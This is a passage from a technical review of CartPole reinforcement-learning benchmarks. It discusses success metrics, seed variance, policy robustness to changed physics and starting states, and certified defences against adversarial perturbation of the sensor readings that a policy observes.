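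These entries are legitimate solutions, and their policies may be better than many learned ones. But their count of zero episodes is not evidence of fast learning, because a person worked out the formula. Entries that do involve learning have the same problem. Oller and colleagues point out that the count leaves out the episodes people use to tune an algorithm's settings, often a significant number. Someone who uses 5,000 episodes for tuning and then solves the task in 50 can report 50.

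### The case for a small task

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) defended small tasks because they require less computing time. Rainbow is a learning algorithm that adds six improvements to DQN. Its developers tested what each improvement contributed on 57 Atari video games. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimated that the evidence for Rainbow required about 34,200 hours on specialised processors, with five runs per game and five days per run, not counting the tuning.

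They repeated the comparison on Cartpole and three other small tasks, adding each improvement to DQN and removing each one from Rainbow. They averaged results over 100 independent runs, and even the slowest task took less than two hours to train on an ordinary processor. As in the original comparison, they concluded that an agent with all the improvements does best overall, but they also found exceptions. For example, predicting the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average sometimes made DQN worse when it was the only improvement added.

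Because the small tasks take little compute, the researchers could also question a standard choice. DQN usually trains with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does. On all of their smaller tasks, squared error gave much better results. They then tested whether this held on 60 Atari games, comparing both losses with two different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights.

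The algorithms were generally robust to changes in the size of the neural network, except on Cartpole. A rule with four weights can solve the task, but a learning algorithm can still have trouble with it, and that trouble may be worth studying.

Failure on Cartpole can be more informative than success. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) includes CartPole-v1 as the simplest possible check, on the grounds that if a method fails there, its other results don't matter. It adds Acrobot, which gives no reward for partial progress, to expose weaknesses that wouldn't show up on Cartpole.

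If a sound method passes the Cartpole test 99 percent of the time and a poor one passes 50 percent of the time, a pass is only weak evidence that a method is sound, because it is about twice as likely from a sound method as from a poor one. A failure is much stronger evidence that the method is poor, because it is 50 times as likely from a poor method. These percentages are illustrative, but the same imbalance exists whenever a task is easy enough for poor methods to pass often. A failure may still come from a programming error or an unsuitable network size, so it is stronger evidence against the particular implementation than against the idea behind it.

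Researchers also use Cart Pole to test finished policies. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) counts it among the three most popular environments for this work. These researchers want to know when a given policy fails, so it doesn't matter that a random search could have produced it.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has three levels of difficulty. Most existing methods learn reasonably well at the lowest level, so they can be compared there, while the highest level leaves plenty of room for improvement. Standard Cartpole offers only the equivalent of the lowest level, and even there many methods reach the same maximum score. Brownlee lists harder versions that researchers adopted because a linear rule solves the original. Some put two poles of different lengths on the cart, or hinge a second pole to the top of the first. Others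 hide the velocities or change the pole's length during the run.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers should spend less effort on raising scores and more on understanding why algorithms behave as they do. On this view, a benchmark can remain useful after scores stop improving. Castro gives the example of the Atari collection, where the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change dramatically with the choice of games. If rankings can change this much within one collection, a ranking from Cartpole alone is weak evidence of how algorithms would rank on other tasks.

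The first blog post reports that a policy gradient method, which gradually makes successful actions more probable, was much slower than random search on Cartpole. It predicts the opposite for tasks with many more variables, where a random change rarely helps. Someone who chose a method for those tasks by its speed on Cartpole would choose random search, which would probably be slower.

### What can still separate two methods

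When two methods both produce policies that score 500, one may need fewer episodes to get there. A comparison should include random search, since a method that needs more episodes than random search gains nothing on this task from its added complexity. The comparison should also use the same definition of success for every method.

Average solving time can also be misleading when it leaves out failed runs. The blog's hill climbing took 7.43 episodes on average, nearly twice as fast as random search, but that average excludes the runs that got stuck, which were more than half of the total. A fair report gives both the share of runs that succeed and how long those runs take.

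The spread between runs matters as much as the average. A training run depends on a random seed, which can determine the initial weights, the starting states and the exploratory actions. Runs of the same method can therefore differ widely by luck alone. If each guess in a random search has a 7.4 percent chance of success, about a third of runs finish within five episodes, while about one in 20 needs more than 40.

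The standard deviation of that waiting time is about 13 episodes, nearly as large as the average. An average over three runs would have a standard error of about 7.5 episodes, so a method that was 30 percent faster could easily look slower. With 100 runs, the standard error falls to about 1.3 episodes.

*OpenAI cartpole evaluation ala iaroslav-ai* (2016) records attempts to reproduce the fastest documented solution to CartPole-v0 at the time, which had taken 29 episodes. The first attempt gave a different result and the second was faster. The user who ran them couldn't explain why, but different seeds are one possible cause.

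The same problem affects harder tasks. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies for simulated robots. Their method tries small random changes to the weights in opposite directions, then moves the weights towards the changes that scored better. With three seeds, a common number in published comparisons, it needed as few episodes as the best methods of the time, or fewer. When they ran a hundred seeds, the results varied widely, and some runs ended with a poor gait.

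Their results also show that a linear solution doesn't by itself make a task easy. Their policies for the most complex robot, a simulated humanoid, were also linear, but training took about 142,600 episodes to reach the target score. In Cartpole, a few dozen guesses are often enough.

After first reaching 500, some learners keep producing good policies, while others get worse, as some of Kurniawan and colleagues' policies did. *NFQ2.0* defines a repeatable learning process as one that keeps improving the policy from episode to episode and arrives at an equally good policy after the same number of episodes in every run. The original 2005 version of its algorithm often failed to do this on real machines, and people had to pick the good controllers by hand from a sequence of uneven ones.

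A researcher could measure this in CartPole-v1 by continuing to train for a fixed number of episodes after the first perfect test and running new test episodes with every checkpoint. If one method passes 95 percent of these later tests and another passes 60 percent, the difference matters to anyone deciding when to stop training, even though the researcher could report a score of 500 for both.

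## Solved controllers under changed physics and starting positions

A policy that consistently scores 500 does so with one particular pole, one push strength and starts within three degrees of upright. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when one of these conditions changes. A policy can cope with a longer pole but fail with weaker pushes, so anyone claiming robustness has to specify which condition changed and by how much.

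The usual test trains a policy in the nominal environment, freezes it, changes one constant and plots the return against that constant. If $J(\pi, c)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ when the constant has the value $c$, the plot shows $J(\pi, c)$ over a set of values $C$. Much of the research on robustness concentrates on the lowest point,

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{c \in C} J(\pi, c).$$

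If the policy keeps learning after the physics or starting positions change, the test instead measures how well it adapts, and a policy that failed immediately after the change may still finish with a good score.

Gymnasium's code calculates the total mass once, when it creates the environment, so changing the pole's mass later does not update the total. If the pole's mass is raised from 0.1 to 1 kg without correcting the total, the simulated motion no longer follows real physics. By calculation, each push then gives the pole more than three times the angular acceleration it should.

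### Relearning after a change

In 1985, Selfridge and colleagues changed the physics of their simulation after the learning system had mastered balancing the pole. They let the system go on learning and counted its failures until it again kept the pole up for 10,000 steps. Their results therefore measure adaptation. They give some indirect evidence about robustness too, because a fully robust controller would have had little to relearn.

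| Change | Failures when learning from scratch | Failures in earlier training on the standard task | Further failures after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times heavier | 86 | 68 | 20 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and as heavy | 119 | 67 | 6 |
| Track of 2 m instead of 4.8 m | more than 250 | 64 | 18, in three stages |

With the heavier pole, performance dropped and the system needed 20 more failures to recover. Selfridge and colleagues concluded that starting from the old solution was clearly more efficient than starting from scratch, which took 86 failures. This holds only if the old controller already exists. Training it took 68 failures, for a total of 88, so learning the light pole first does not reduce the number of failures.

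Training on an easier version of the task first can reduce the total number of failures needed to learn a harder one. Learning the standard pole and then switching to the short pole took 73 failures in total, compared with 119 for learning the short pole directly. For the short track, the system trained on 4.8 m, then 4 m, 3 m and 2 m, which took 82 failures in total, compared with more than 250 for learning the short track directly.

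The short pole was harder than the heavy one to learn from scratch, but the controller trained on the standard pole adapted to it more easily. The equations of motion suggest why. Both changes make a small tilt grow by nearly 10 percent per step, compared with 8 percent for the standard pole. But a single push turns the heavy pole about 18 percent less than the standard one and the short pole about 50 percent more. A correction that stopped the standard pole in time may therefore come too late for the heavy pole, but it is more than strong enough for the short one. The larger effect of each push also makes the short pole easier to knock over by mistake, which would most hinder a controller learning from scratch.

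In another experiment, Selfridge and colleagues roughly imitated a tilted track by making the pushes unequal, with 12 newtons to the right and 8 to the left, or the reverse. A system that had learned with one bias did poorly with the other. To keep the cart in place, the system has to push right 40 percent of the time when the right push is stronger and 60 percent when the left push is stronger.

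They then switched the bias back and forth several times, training the system to the 10,000-step standard after each switch. Eventually it could balance the pole under both biases without failing. A table of 162 entries could therefore represent a policy that handled both, but the system found one only after practising with both.

If a policy is frozen and deterministic, a tester can tell from recorded cart positions how it would do on a shorter track, without running a new test. Track length doesn't change how the cart moves, so the policy will fail on a 2 m track in exactly those episodes in which the cart went more than 1 m from the middle of the longer track.

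### Frozen policies under weaker pushes and random actions

For CartPole-v1 itself, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, designed a test with three kinds of change. They train a policy in the nominal environment and change the conditions only during the evaluation:

- With a probability between 0.3 and 1, the environment ignores the policy's choice and pushes in a random direction.
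- The strength of the push drops from 80 percent of its normal value to zero.
- The pole's length ranges from a quarter of the normal value to twice that value.

If the environment ignores every action or the push has zero force, all policies perform equally badly. With zero force, a pole that starts at rest with a typical tilt of 0.025 rad falls after about 37 steps. These extreme settings are useful for checking the test, but they can't separate a good policy from a bad one.

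A push at 10 percent of normal strength can still hold a motionless pole at a lean of 5.3 degrees. The worst standard start, with the pole both leaning and moving outward, is equivalent to a lean of about 3.6 degrees, so a good policy could still save every standard start. It would have much less room for mistakes, because a push this weak cannot bring back a pole that comes to rest near the 12-degree limit, which takes at least 23 percent of normal strength.

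Random actions are more dangerous because they can come in an unlucky sequence. By calculation from the simulator's update rule, a pole that starts upright and motionless can take five pushes in a row in the wrong direction without falling, but not six. When the environment replaces 30 percent of actions with random ones, about 15 percent of all pushes go against the policy's choice. Six wrong pushes in a row occur in about 0.5 percent of 500-step episodes at that rate, and in about 22 percent when the environment replaces 60 percent of actions. Actual failures would be more common, since a mixture of wrong and right pushes can also topple the pole.

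The same calculation shows why short poles leave less room for error. At a quarter of the normal length, a single push changes the pole's angular velocity by 1.2 rad/s instead of 0.29, and three wrong pushes in a row are enough to make it fall.

Ghosh and colleagues average each result over 20 episodes and three independent training runs. This is enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not a small failure rate. If a policy completed all 20 episodes under a given change, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate under that change would still be about 14 percent.

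### Heavier carts, longer poles and stronger gravity

Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, used much wider ranges. They varied the cart's mass, the pole's mass and length, and gravity, one at a time. The policies came from two standard learning algorithms, double DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimization). Policies from ordinary training performed worse as the constants moved away from their nominal values, while those from a robust training method held up better.

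Multiplying a constant by ten doesn't make the task ten times harder. The table below gives three effects of the most extreme values, calculated for small tilts. The last column is the largest tilt from which a push can bring a motionless pole back upright.

| Condition | Growth of a small tilt per step | Change in the pole's angular velocity per push | Steepest lean a push can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
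| Standard task | 7.9% | 0.29 rad/s | 43° |
| Pole mass 3 kg instead of 0.1 | 11.6% | 0.17 rad/s | 14° |
| Cart mass 5 kg instead of 1 | 7.7% | 0.06 rad/s | 11° |
| Gravity 30 instead of 9.8 | 13.9% | 0.29 rad/s | 17° |
| Pole half as long | 11.2% | 0.59 rad/s | 43° |
| Pole ten times as long | 2.5% | 0.03 rad/s | 43° |

Even with a pole 30 times heavier than normal, the push is strong enough to move the pole back toward upright anywhere inside the 12-degree limit. With the heaviest cart, the push is slightly too weak, but only when the pole is within a degree of the limit. So if a frozen policy fails under these changes, a lack of force is rarely the whole explanation. Usually the policy chooses the wrong push, or the right one too late.

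A long pole, for example, falls so slowly that a person would find it much easier to balance, but it also responds slowly to each push. A policy trained on a pole that responds more strongly may drive the cart a long way before the long pole starts to come back.

The study's summary statistic could hide failures. Wang, Gadot and colleagues trained 40 policies with double DQN and 20 with PPO, tested each for 30 episodes under every change, and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. This gives a stable estimate of how a typical training run performs. But up to ten of the 40 double DQN policies could drop the pole immediately without affecting the reported figure, which matters to someone who plans to use a single policy.

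### A policy that lasts 10,000 steps, until something changes

The most detailed published figures come from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They trained one policy in the ordinary way and another with a robust method, and ran each 1,000 times at 11 levels of disturbance. An episode counted as a success only if it lasted 10,000 steps.

| Disturbance level | Ordinary: successes | Ordinary: mean steps | Ordinary: shortest run | Robust: successes | Robust: mean steps | Robust: shortest run |
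|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 90% | 9,542 | 352 | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 6,118 | 115 | 99.8% | 9,994 | 6,625 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,961 | 151 | 99.2% | 9,971 | 406 |
| 5 | 0% | 615 | 97 | 92% | 9,626 | 73 |
| 7 | 0% | 413 | 108 | 73.3% | 8,519 | 90 |
| 10 | 0% | 356 | 78 | 48.5% | 7,121 | 81 |

Without a disturbance, each policy kept the pole up for more than three minutes in all 1,000 of its attempts, far more than CartPole-v1 requires. At disturbance level 3, the robust policy still succeeded in 99.2 percent of its episodes, while the ordinary one succeeded in only one of 1,000.

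A 500-step limit would have hidden the early signs of trouble. At level 1, the ordinary policy's failed episodes lasted about 5,400 steps on average, which is possible only if at least 95 percent of all its episodes reached step 500. No episode ended before step 352, so its average score with a 500-step limit would have been at least 492, above the threshold of 475.

After each step, the disturbance multiplies the whole next state by $1+\delta$, where the disturbance level limits the size of $\delta$. This doesn't correspond to a heavier pole or a weaker push. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 and the cart is one unit from the middle of the track. The disturbance then moves the cart a further 0.01 units outward on every step, as if it had an extra velocity of 0.5 units per second. The effect on the pole is much smaller, with its tilt growing by about 9 percent per step instead of 8. The disturbance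 therefore probably causes the most trouble for policies that respond only weakly to the cart's position, and the late failures at level 1 are consistent with this.

Robust training made failures much rarer, but it didn't make the worst ones less severe. At level 5, the robust policy's shortest run lasted 73 steps, compared with 97 for the ordinary policy. The experiment compares only one policy of each kind, so some of the difference in their success rates could come from chance variation between training runs.

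### When a change makes no difference

Some policies should hardly notice a change in the physics. The linear rule from the previous section, which pushes right when a weighted sum of the four variables is positive, shows why. The stability conditions given there assumed the standard pole. For a pole of any half-length $l$, only the condition on $k_4$ changes, and it becomes

$$k_4 > \tfrac{4}{3}\,l\,k_2.$$

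The stability conditions don't depend on the masses, gravity or the strength of the push. As long as the pushes are strong enough to keep the weighted sum near zero, a rule that is stable with a light pole is also stable with a heavy one. The rule also remains stable when the push is stronger in one direction, because it responds to the cart's drift by choosing the weaker push more often. A suitable linear rule should keep working without further learning in the situations where the 1985 table failed.

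The length of the pole does matter. With the earlier weights of 1, 2, 20 and 4, the condition on $k_4$ holds until the pole is three times its standard length. Beyond that, each push leads to another in the same direction, and the rule fails. If the last weight is 2 instead of 4, the rule is still stable with the standard pole, but it fails beyond 1.5 times the standard length.

Both rules are stable in the nominal environment, so training does not favor the one with the wider margin. The slowly drifting cart described earlier is also close to failure, because a slightly different pole might raise its drift from 0.2 to 0.25 units per second, enough to take it off the track before the episode ended.

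A small change is therefore likely to have no effect on a policy with a wide margin, but may cause a sudden collapse in one that barely reaches step 500. The calculation applies only to rules that can switch the direction of the push quickly enough. It is least reliable for very short poles, where one push can carry the weighted sum far past zero. A neural network may also behave like a linear rule near the states in its training data and quite differently elsewhere.

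### Wider starting positions

Gymnasium's `reset` function has an option to change the bounds of the start distribution. It applies the same lower and upper bound to all four variables. For example, with bounds of -0.2 and 0.2, the pole can start up to 11.5 degrees from vertical, just inside the failure limit.

These starts are much harder for a policy. The pole's worst standard start is a lean of 0.05 rad with an outward speed of 0.05 rad/s. By calculation, a policy could begin with four wrong pushes and still save the pole. From 0.2 rad and 0.2 rad/s, the correct push saves it, but after one wrong push the policy fails on the next step. A policy that reacted a little late could score 500 from every standard start and fail from many of these.

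The same bounds barely test the cart's starting position. A cart that starts 0.2 units from the middle still has more than 90 percent of the distance to the end of the track left. Wider bounds don't solve this, because many episodes would then start with the pole already past 12 degrees. To test starts near the end of the track, a programmer has to set the four state variables directly.

Some failures from wider starts are unavoidable. If the pole starts at 11 degrees and swings outward at 1 rad/s, it crosses the angle limit on the first step whichever way the policy pushes. A fair test excludes such starts or compares the policy with the best possible performance from the same states.

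### Training for more than one environment

The simplest way to prepare a policy for change is to vary the physics during training, which researchers call domain randomization. Each episode might use a different pole length, for instance. The learner then maximises its average return over all the lengths. Robust methods instead try to maximise the return in the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_c\left[J(\pi,c)\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi\; \min_{c \in C} J(\pi,c).$$

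Suppose one policy scores 500 with nine pole lengths and 100 with a tenth, while another scores 450 with all ten. The first has the higher average, 460 to 450, but the second has the higher worst-case score, 450 to 100. Choosing by worst-case score therefore means scoring 50 points lower with the standard pole if that is one of the nine.

Part of this drop in performance arises because CartPole-v1's observation doesn't include the pole's length, so a standard policy, which uses only the current observation, has to apply the same rule to every pole. A policy with memory could do better. If nothing else changes, doubling the pole's length halves the change in angular velocity caused by one push from upright. The policy could work out the length from that response and adjust its later pushes without further training.

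To make training harder without knowing what will change, Wang, Gadot and colleagues developed a method called EWoK. It needs a simulation with some randomness, so they added small random shifts to the cart's position after every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 units. At each step, the method draws 15 possible next states and picks one, with a preference for bad outcomes. The probability of picking state $s_i$ is proportional to

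$$\exp\left(-\frac{v(s_i) - \bar v}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $v(s_i)$ is the learner's estimate of the return from that state, $\bar v$ is the average over the 15 states, and $\kappa$ sets how hostile the simulation is. If there were only two candidates, with estimates of 99.0 and 99.2, and $\kappa$ were 0.1, the method would pick the worse one 88 percent of the time. The learning algorithm itself stays the same. It simply practises in an unusually unlucky world.

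In the Cartpole tests, EWoK outperformed domain randomization when the physics changed, even though domain randomization had a separate policy for each constant, trained with changes to that constant. The EWoK policies were trained only in the nominal environment and then tested on all the changes. EWoK may have done better because the random shifts in its training kept moving the cart towards worse positions, so the policy had to learn to bring it back. In another task, where a simulated robot had to run, EWoK earned less reward than ordinary training in the nominal environment but more when conditions changed.

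Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a cost in Cartpole itself. They trained policies with a pole length of 0.75 and tested them with other lengths for 200 episodes each, with a limit of 200 steps. One of their methods, robust DQN, also used 15 alternative lengths, which they drew at random around 0.75. When DQN updates $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the return after action $a$ in state $s$, the robust version uses the target

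$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i}\, \max_{a'} Q(s'_i, a'),$$

where $s'_i$ is the next state that the pole would reach with length $i$.

The robust DQN policy performed well when the pole's length changed but poorly at the length it had trained on. Derman and colleagues attribute the poor performance to excessive caution. The minimum selects the worst length separately at every step, so the policy is trained for a pole that can be long at one step and short at the next. A real pole keeps its length, so the policy loses performance by guarding against combinations that never occur.

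The same caution had a more extreme effect in another of their tasks, in which a rover crosses a grid. During training, each move towards the goal had a 0.5 percent chance of ending in failure, but the robust method also accounted for much higher risks. The resulting policy never reached the goal, even at the 0.5 percent risk used in training. A policy can't avoid risk this way in Cartpole, because the pole falls if the policy stops balancing it.

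Derman and colleagues reduced the caution by adding a bonus for exploring actions whose worst-case value was still uncertain. Their method, DQN-URBE, produced the policy that did best both at the training length and with longer poles. An exploration bonus without the worst-case calculation produced the policy most sensitive to changes in length.

They also changed the pole during training, as Selfridge and colleagues had done, lengthening it from 0.75 to 1.25 after both learners had settled on a policy. DQN-URBE recovered and reached the maximum reward, while robust DQN never returned to its earlier best. A learner can thus produce a policy that tolerates a range of poles and still adapt poorly when the pole changes.

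### From an imperfect model to the real thing

Anyone who trains a policy in simulation and uses it elsewhere faces all of these changes together, usually without knowing how large they are. Selfridge and colleagues expected such changes in robots because bearings wear out and lubricants thicken or thin with temperature.

*Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control with Active Uncertainty Reduction* (Patwardhan and Wang, 2019) addresses model errors directly. Its method takes a small number of samples from the original environment and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and the reward and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. For Cartpole, which has four state variables and one action, the recommended number of initial samples would be 50. The method then collects more samples in regions where the model is uncertain and which the policy is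 likely to visit, until the model reaches a set level of confidence.

The policy trains entirely inside this model. To keep it from exploiting the model's mistakes, Patwardhan and Wang subtract three standard deviations from every predicted reward. This penalty is largest where the model is least certain, so the policy learns to stay where the predictions are reliable. They then test the policy in the original environment to measure how well it transfers from the approximate model to the actual task.

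A physical cart would add effects that CartPole-v1 omits, and friction is probably one of the milder ones. If friction opposes the cart's motion with a force of 1 newton, a cart moving right receives a net force of 9 newtons from a push to the right and 11 from a push to the left. This imbalance resembles the unequal pushes of 1985, but it is half as large and reverses whenever the cart changes direction.

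Delay is harder to correct. If every push takes effect three steps (0.06 seconds) late, the cart receives three more pushes in the old direction after the policy decides to reverse. When the pole is near vertical, these pushes change its angular velocity by almost 0.9 rad/s before the correction begins. A policy that received its last few actions along with the current observation could allow for this, but CartPole-v1 has no delay, so training on it doesn't teach this skill. A tester can measure the effect in simulation by delaying each action by a few steps.

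Jervis and Fallside avoided the problem of transfer by training the controller on the physical rig. It could adjust to the real friction and delays from the start, but a real pole fell whenever it made a mistake.

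## Disturbed observations, deliberate attacks and formal guarantees

A policy in CartPole-v1 receives readings that are exact apart from rounding, so even a perfect record doesn't show how the policy would cope with a faulty sensor. If the sensor reports the wrong angle, the policy can push the wrong way even when the pole's length and the strength of the push are unchanged.

The simplest fault is a constant error. Suppose the earlier linear rule, with weights of 1, 2, 20 and 4, uses a sensor that always reports the pole 0.075 rad (4.3 degrees) too far to the right. The rule keeps the weighted sum of its readings near zero. By the same small-angle calculation as before, the pole ends up close to upright, but the cart hovers 1.5 units left of the centre, where the position term cancels the false angle: $-1.5 + 20 \times 0.075 = 0$. The policy still scores 500. With an error of more than 0.12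 rad, the cart's resting place would be beyond the end of the track, and the policy would fail.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Random noise changes from step to step, so if it causes a wrong push, the policy can usually correct the mistake using the next few readings. An attacker instead chooses every error, within a size limit, to do the most harm.

An attacker who introduces an error of 0.075 into each of the four readings can shift the linear rule's weighted sum by $0.075 \times (1+2+20+4) \approx 2.0$. One push changes the sum by only about 0.8, and the rule normally keeps the sum close to zero, so the attacker can decide the direction of most pushes. The attacker loses this control once the true sum passes 2.0, after about three wrong pushes, but can wait for the rule to recover and then interfere again.

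Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the effects of random and deliberate observation errors. They trained a small DQN network on exact observations, in a two-action Cartpole with a maximum return of 200. The policy scored 200 without errors. Its average return fell to 145 with random errors of up to 0.5 in each reading, and to 105 with deliberate errors of only 0.075. The random errors did less damage even though they could be almost seven times larger, and an error of 0.5 rad in the angle is more than twice the failure limit.

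The same size limit applies to the errors in all four readings, although the readings have different scales. An error of 0.075 is about 3 percent of the distance from the middle of the track to its end, but 36 percent of the angle at which the pole counts as fallen.

The return of 105 is also only an estimate of the worst case, because finding the most harmful errors exactly would take too much computation. Everett and colleagues approximated them with an attack that uses the network's weights to calculate which direction of change in the readings most favours the worse push, then moves every reading as far as the limit allows. A better attack might lower the score further.

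### Choosing the push with the best worst case

In state $s$, an ordinary DQN policy chooses the push $a$ with the higher estimated value $Q(s,a)$. If the readings may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the true state could be anywhere in a small box $B$ around the reported one. The defence, called CARRL, aims to choose the push that looks best in its own worst case:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \min_{s \in B} Q(s,a).$$

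Suppose the network assigns a value of 90 to a left push and 92 to a right push in the reported state. Across the whole box, the value of the left push ranges from 85 to 95 and that of the right push from 60 to 98. An ordinary DQN policy pushes right because 92 is higher than 90. CARRL compares the lowest values, 85 and 60, and therefore pushes left.

Finding the exact minimum would be too slow for a policy that has to act in real time. The network consists of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. When errors in the readings could put a unit on either side of zero, CARRL replaces its bent response with straight lines that enclose it. The network's output then has a simple lower bound of the form

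$$Q_l(a) = c_a + \sum_i A_{a,i}\, s_i - \sum_i \epsilon_i\, |A_{a,i}|,$$

where $s_i$ are the reported values and the straight lines determine $c_a$ and $A_{a,i}$. The last sum is the most that errors in the readings can take away. The bound may be lower than the true minimum, but never higher. On an ordinary processor, each decision took 0.68 milliseconds instead of 0.24, far less than the 20 milliseconds between Cartpole steps.

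Under the attack of size 0.075, CARRL restored the return from 105 to 200 when it allowed for errors of up to 0.1 in each reading. With a much larger allowance, the score fell steeply, whatever the size of the actual errors. If the sensor reports an upright pole and the allowance is 0.2, the box includes poles leaning 11.5 degrees to either side. Either push is disastrous for some of these poles, so comparing the worst cases gives little basis for choosing between the pushes. The straight-line bounds also become less accurate as the box grows.

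The best allowance was close to the size of the attack. For random noise, it was smaller than the largest possible error, probably because noise rarely produces the most harmful combination. For a sensor with normally distributed errors, Everett and colleagues suggest an allowance of two standard deviations, which covers about 95 percent of errors in one reading. But with four independent readings, all four errors would be within the allowance only about 83 percent of the time.

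CARRL also calculates the most value its choice could give up. In the example, no push can be worth more than 98 and the chosen push is worth at least 85, so the loss is at most 13. These figures are the network's estimates of future return. The guarantee depends on training having made them correct, and it doesn't prove that the pole will stay up.

### Three policies with the same maximum score

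Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, compared how easily an attacker could make three policies fail. The policies were trained to the maximum return of 500 with DQN, PPO2 (a version of PPO) and A2C, an actor-critic method. The attacker was a DQN learner. At each step, it could leave the policy alone or disturb its observation, and a disturbance always made the policy choose the worse push.

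The attacker's reward rose by one point for each point of return that the policy lost and fell by one point for each disturbance. In another experiment, the attacker could make at most five disturbances.

| Policy | Average disturbances, no budget | Average return lost | Return lost with a budget of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 | 224 |

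Without a budget, the policies failed almost equally quickly, lasting about 9, 10 and 12 steps on average. Even from the worst standard start, a pole takes eight steps to fall if every push is wrong, so the attacker was nearly as fast as possible. It needed fewer than two more disturbances to make the A2C policy fail than to make the DQN policy fail.

With the budget of five, the DQN policy had an average return of 37.5 and the A2C policy 276, a large difference that their equal scores of 500 without attacks hadn't shown. Five wrong pushes in a row aren't quite enough to topple an upright, motionless pole, so the attacker has to act when the pole is already leaning or moving. A policy that keeps the pole steadier may offer fewer such chances, although Behzadan and Hsu didn't test this explanation.

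The budget wasn't a strict limit. In the published procedure, the attacker loses five points instead of one for each disturbance beyond the fifth, a small penalty compared with the gain from ending an episode hundreds of steps early. The results for this experiment also come from the attacker's training, whereas the other averages come from a separate test. Each algorithm was represented by only one policy, trained for anywhere from 100,000 to a million steps, so the ranking is weak evidence about the algorithms in general.

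Most of the disturbances came at the start of the episode, which Behzadan and Hsu contrast with an earlier assumption that attacks work best near the end. But their attacker had a reason to act early, because every step it waited gave the policy another point. The figures therefore show how many disturbances were enough to make the policy fail quickly, and an attacker that could wait for a vulnerable moment without penalty might need fewer.

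### A lower bound from added noise

A failed attack doesn't show that a stronger one would also fail. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) calculates bounds that hold for every attack below a given size. The method obtains them by adding random noise to the policy's observations.

Suppose normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ already blurs every reading. An attacker who shifts the readings by much less than $\sigma$ makes little difference to the range of readings the policy is likely to receive, and so can't change the range of likely returns very much. If the attacker can shift the readings by up to $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, the median return under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile of the returns under noise alone:

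$$p' = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 200 steps, $p'$ is about 7.9 percent. If fewer than 7.9 percent of noisy episodes end early, the median return under any such attack is still 200, apart from the uncertainty of estimating this share from a sample. For 500 steps, the share would have to be below 1.3 percent, because the attacker has more opportunities to interfere.

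A median of 200 is much weaker than a perfect record, since almost half of the episodes could still fail. Wu and colleagues also derive a bound on the average return, but they consider it too loose for practical use. In this example, it subtracts 226 points from a return that can't exceed 200.

Both bounds apply only to the policy with noise added to its observations, not to the original policy. They also don't cover an attacker who adapts to the noise during the episode. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds noise in the same way and allows for an adaptive attacker, but Wu and colleagues point out that it limits the total disturbance over the episode instead of the disturbance at each step.

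Another of their methods checks individual pushes. It averages the network's estimate for each push over many noisy versions of the same observation, then scales the averages to lie between 0 and 1. If the better push has a scaled value of $q_1$ and the other has $q_2$, no error smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

can change the choice. With values of 0.9 and 0.8 and $\sigma = 0.1$, this radius is 0.022. With 0.95 and 0.94, it is only 0.0045. The two values are often close in Cartpole because a single wrong push is easy to correct. Keeping every push the same is therefore a stricter requirement than keeping the pole up.

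The method can also bound the return when errors do change the pushes. It searches every sequence of pushes that errors of a given size could cause and takes the lowest return as the bound. For Cartpole, Wu and colleagues ran this search for only ten steps from one starting state, because the number of sequences can double with each step. By the calculation above, no standard episode can end before step 8, so this bound could only lie between 8 and 10 for any policy, even one that always pushed the wrong way. Confidence in the bound also falls with each state that an attacker could exploit. If the method is 95 percent reliable for each one, ten such states reduce the overall confidence to about 60 percent.

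Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods on CartPole-v0. With little added noise, the methods were hard to tell apart. With more noise, CARRL had an advantage, although RadialRL, which trains the network on a worst-case version of its error, sometimes beat it on the return bounds. Ordinary DQN also tolerated noise well in Cartpole.

Some methods had the same returns under the attacks that Wu and colleagues tried but very different guaranteed returns. A stronger attack might separate them, or the calculation might have underestimated the worst-case returns of some networks more than others. A low guaranteed return therefore isn't evidence that a policy will fail.

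### Stability and Lyapunov functions

All these return bounds cover a fixed number of steps. Control theory has older tools for showing that a system will behave well forever.

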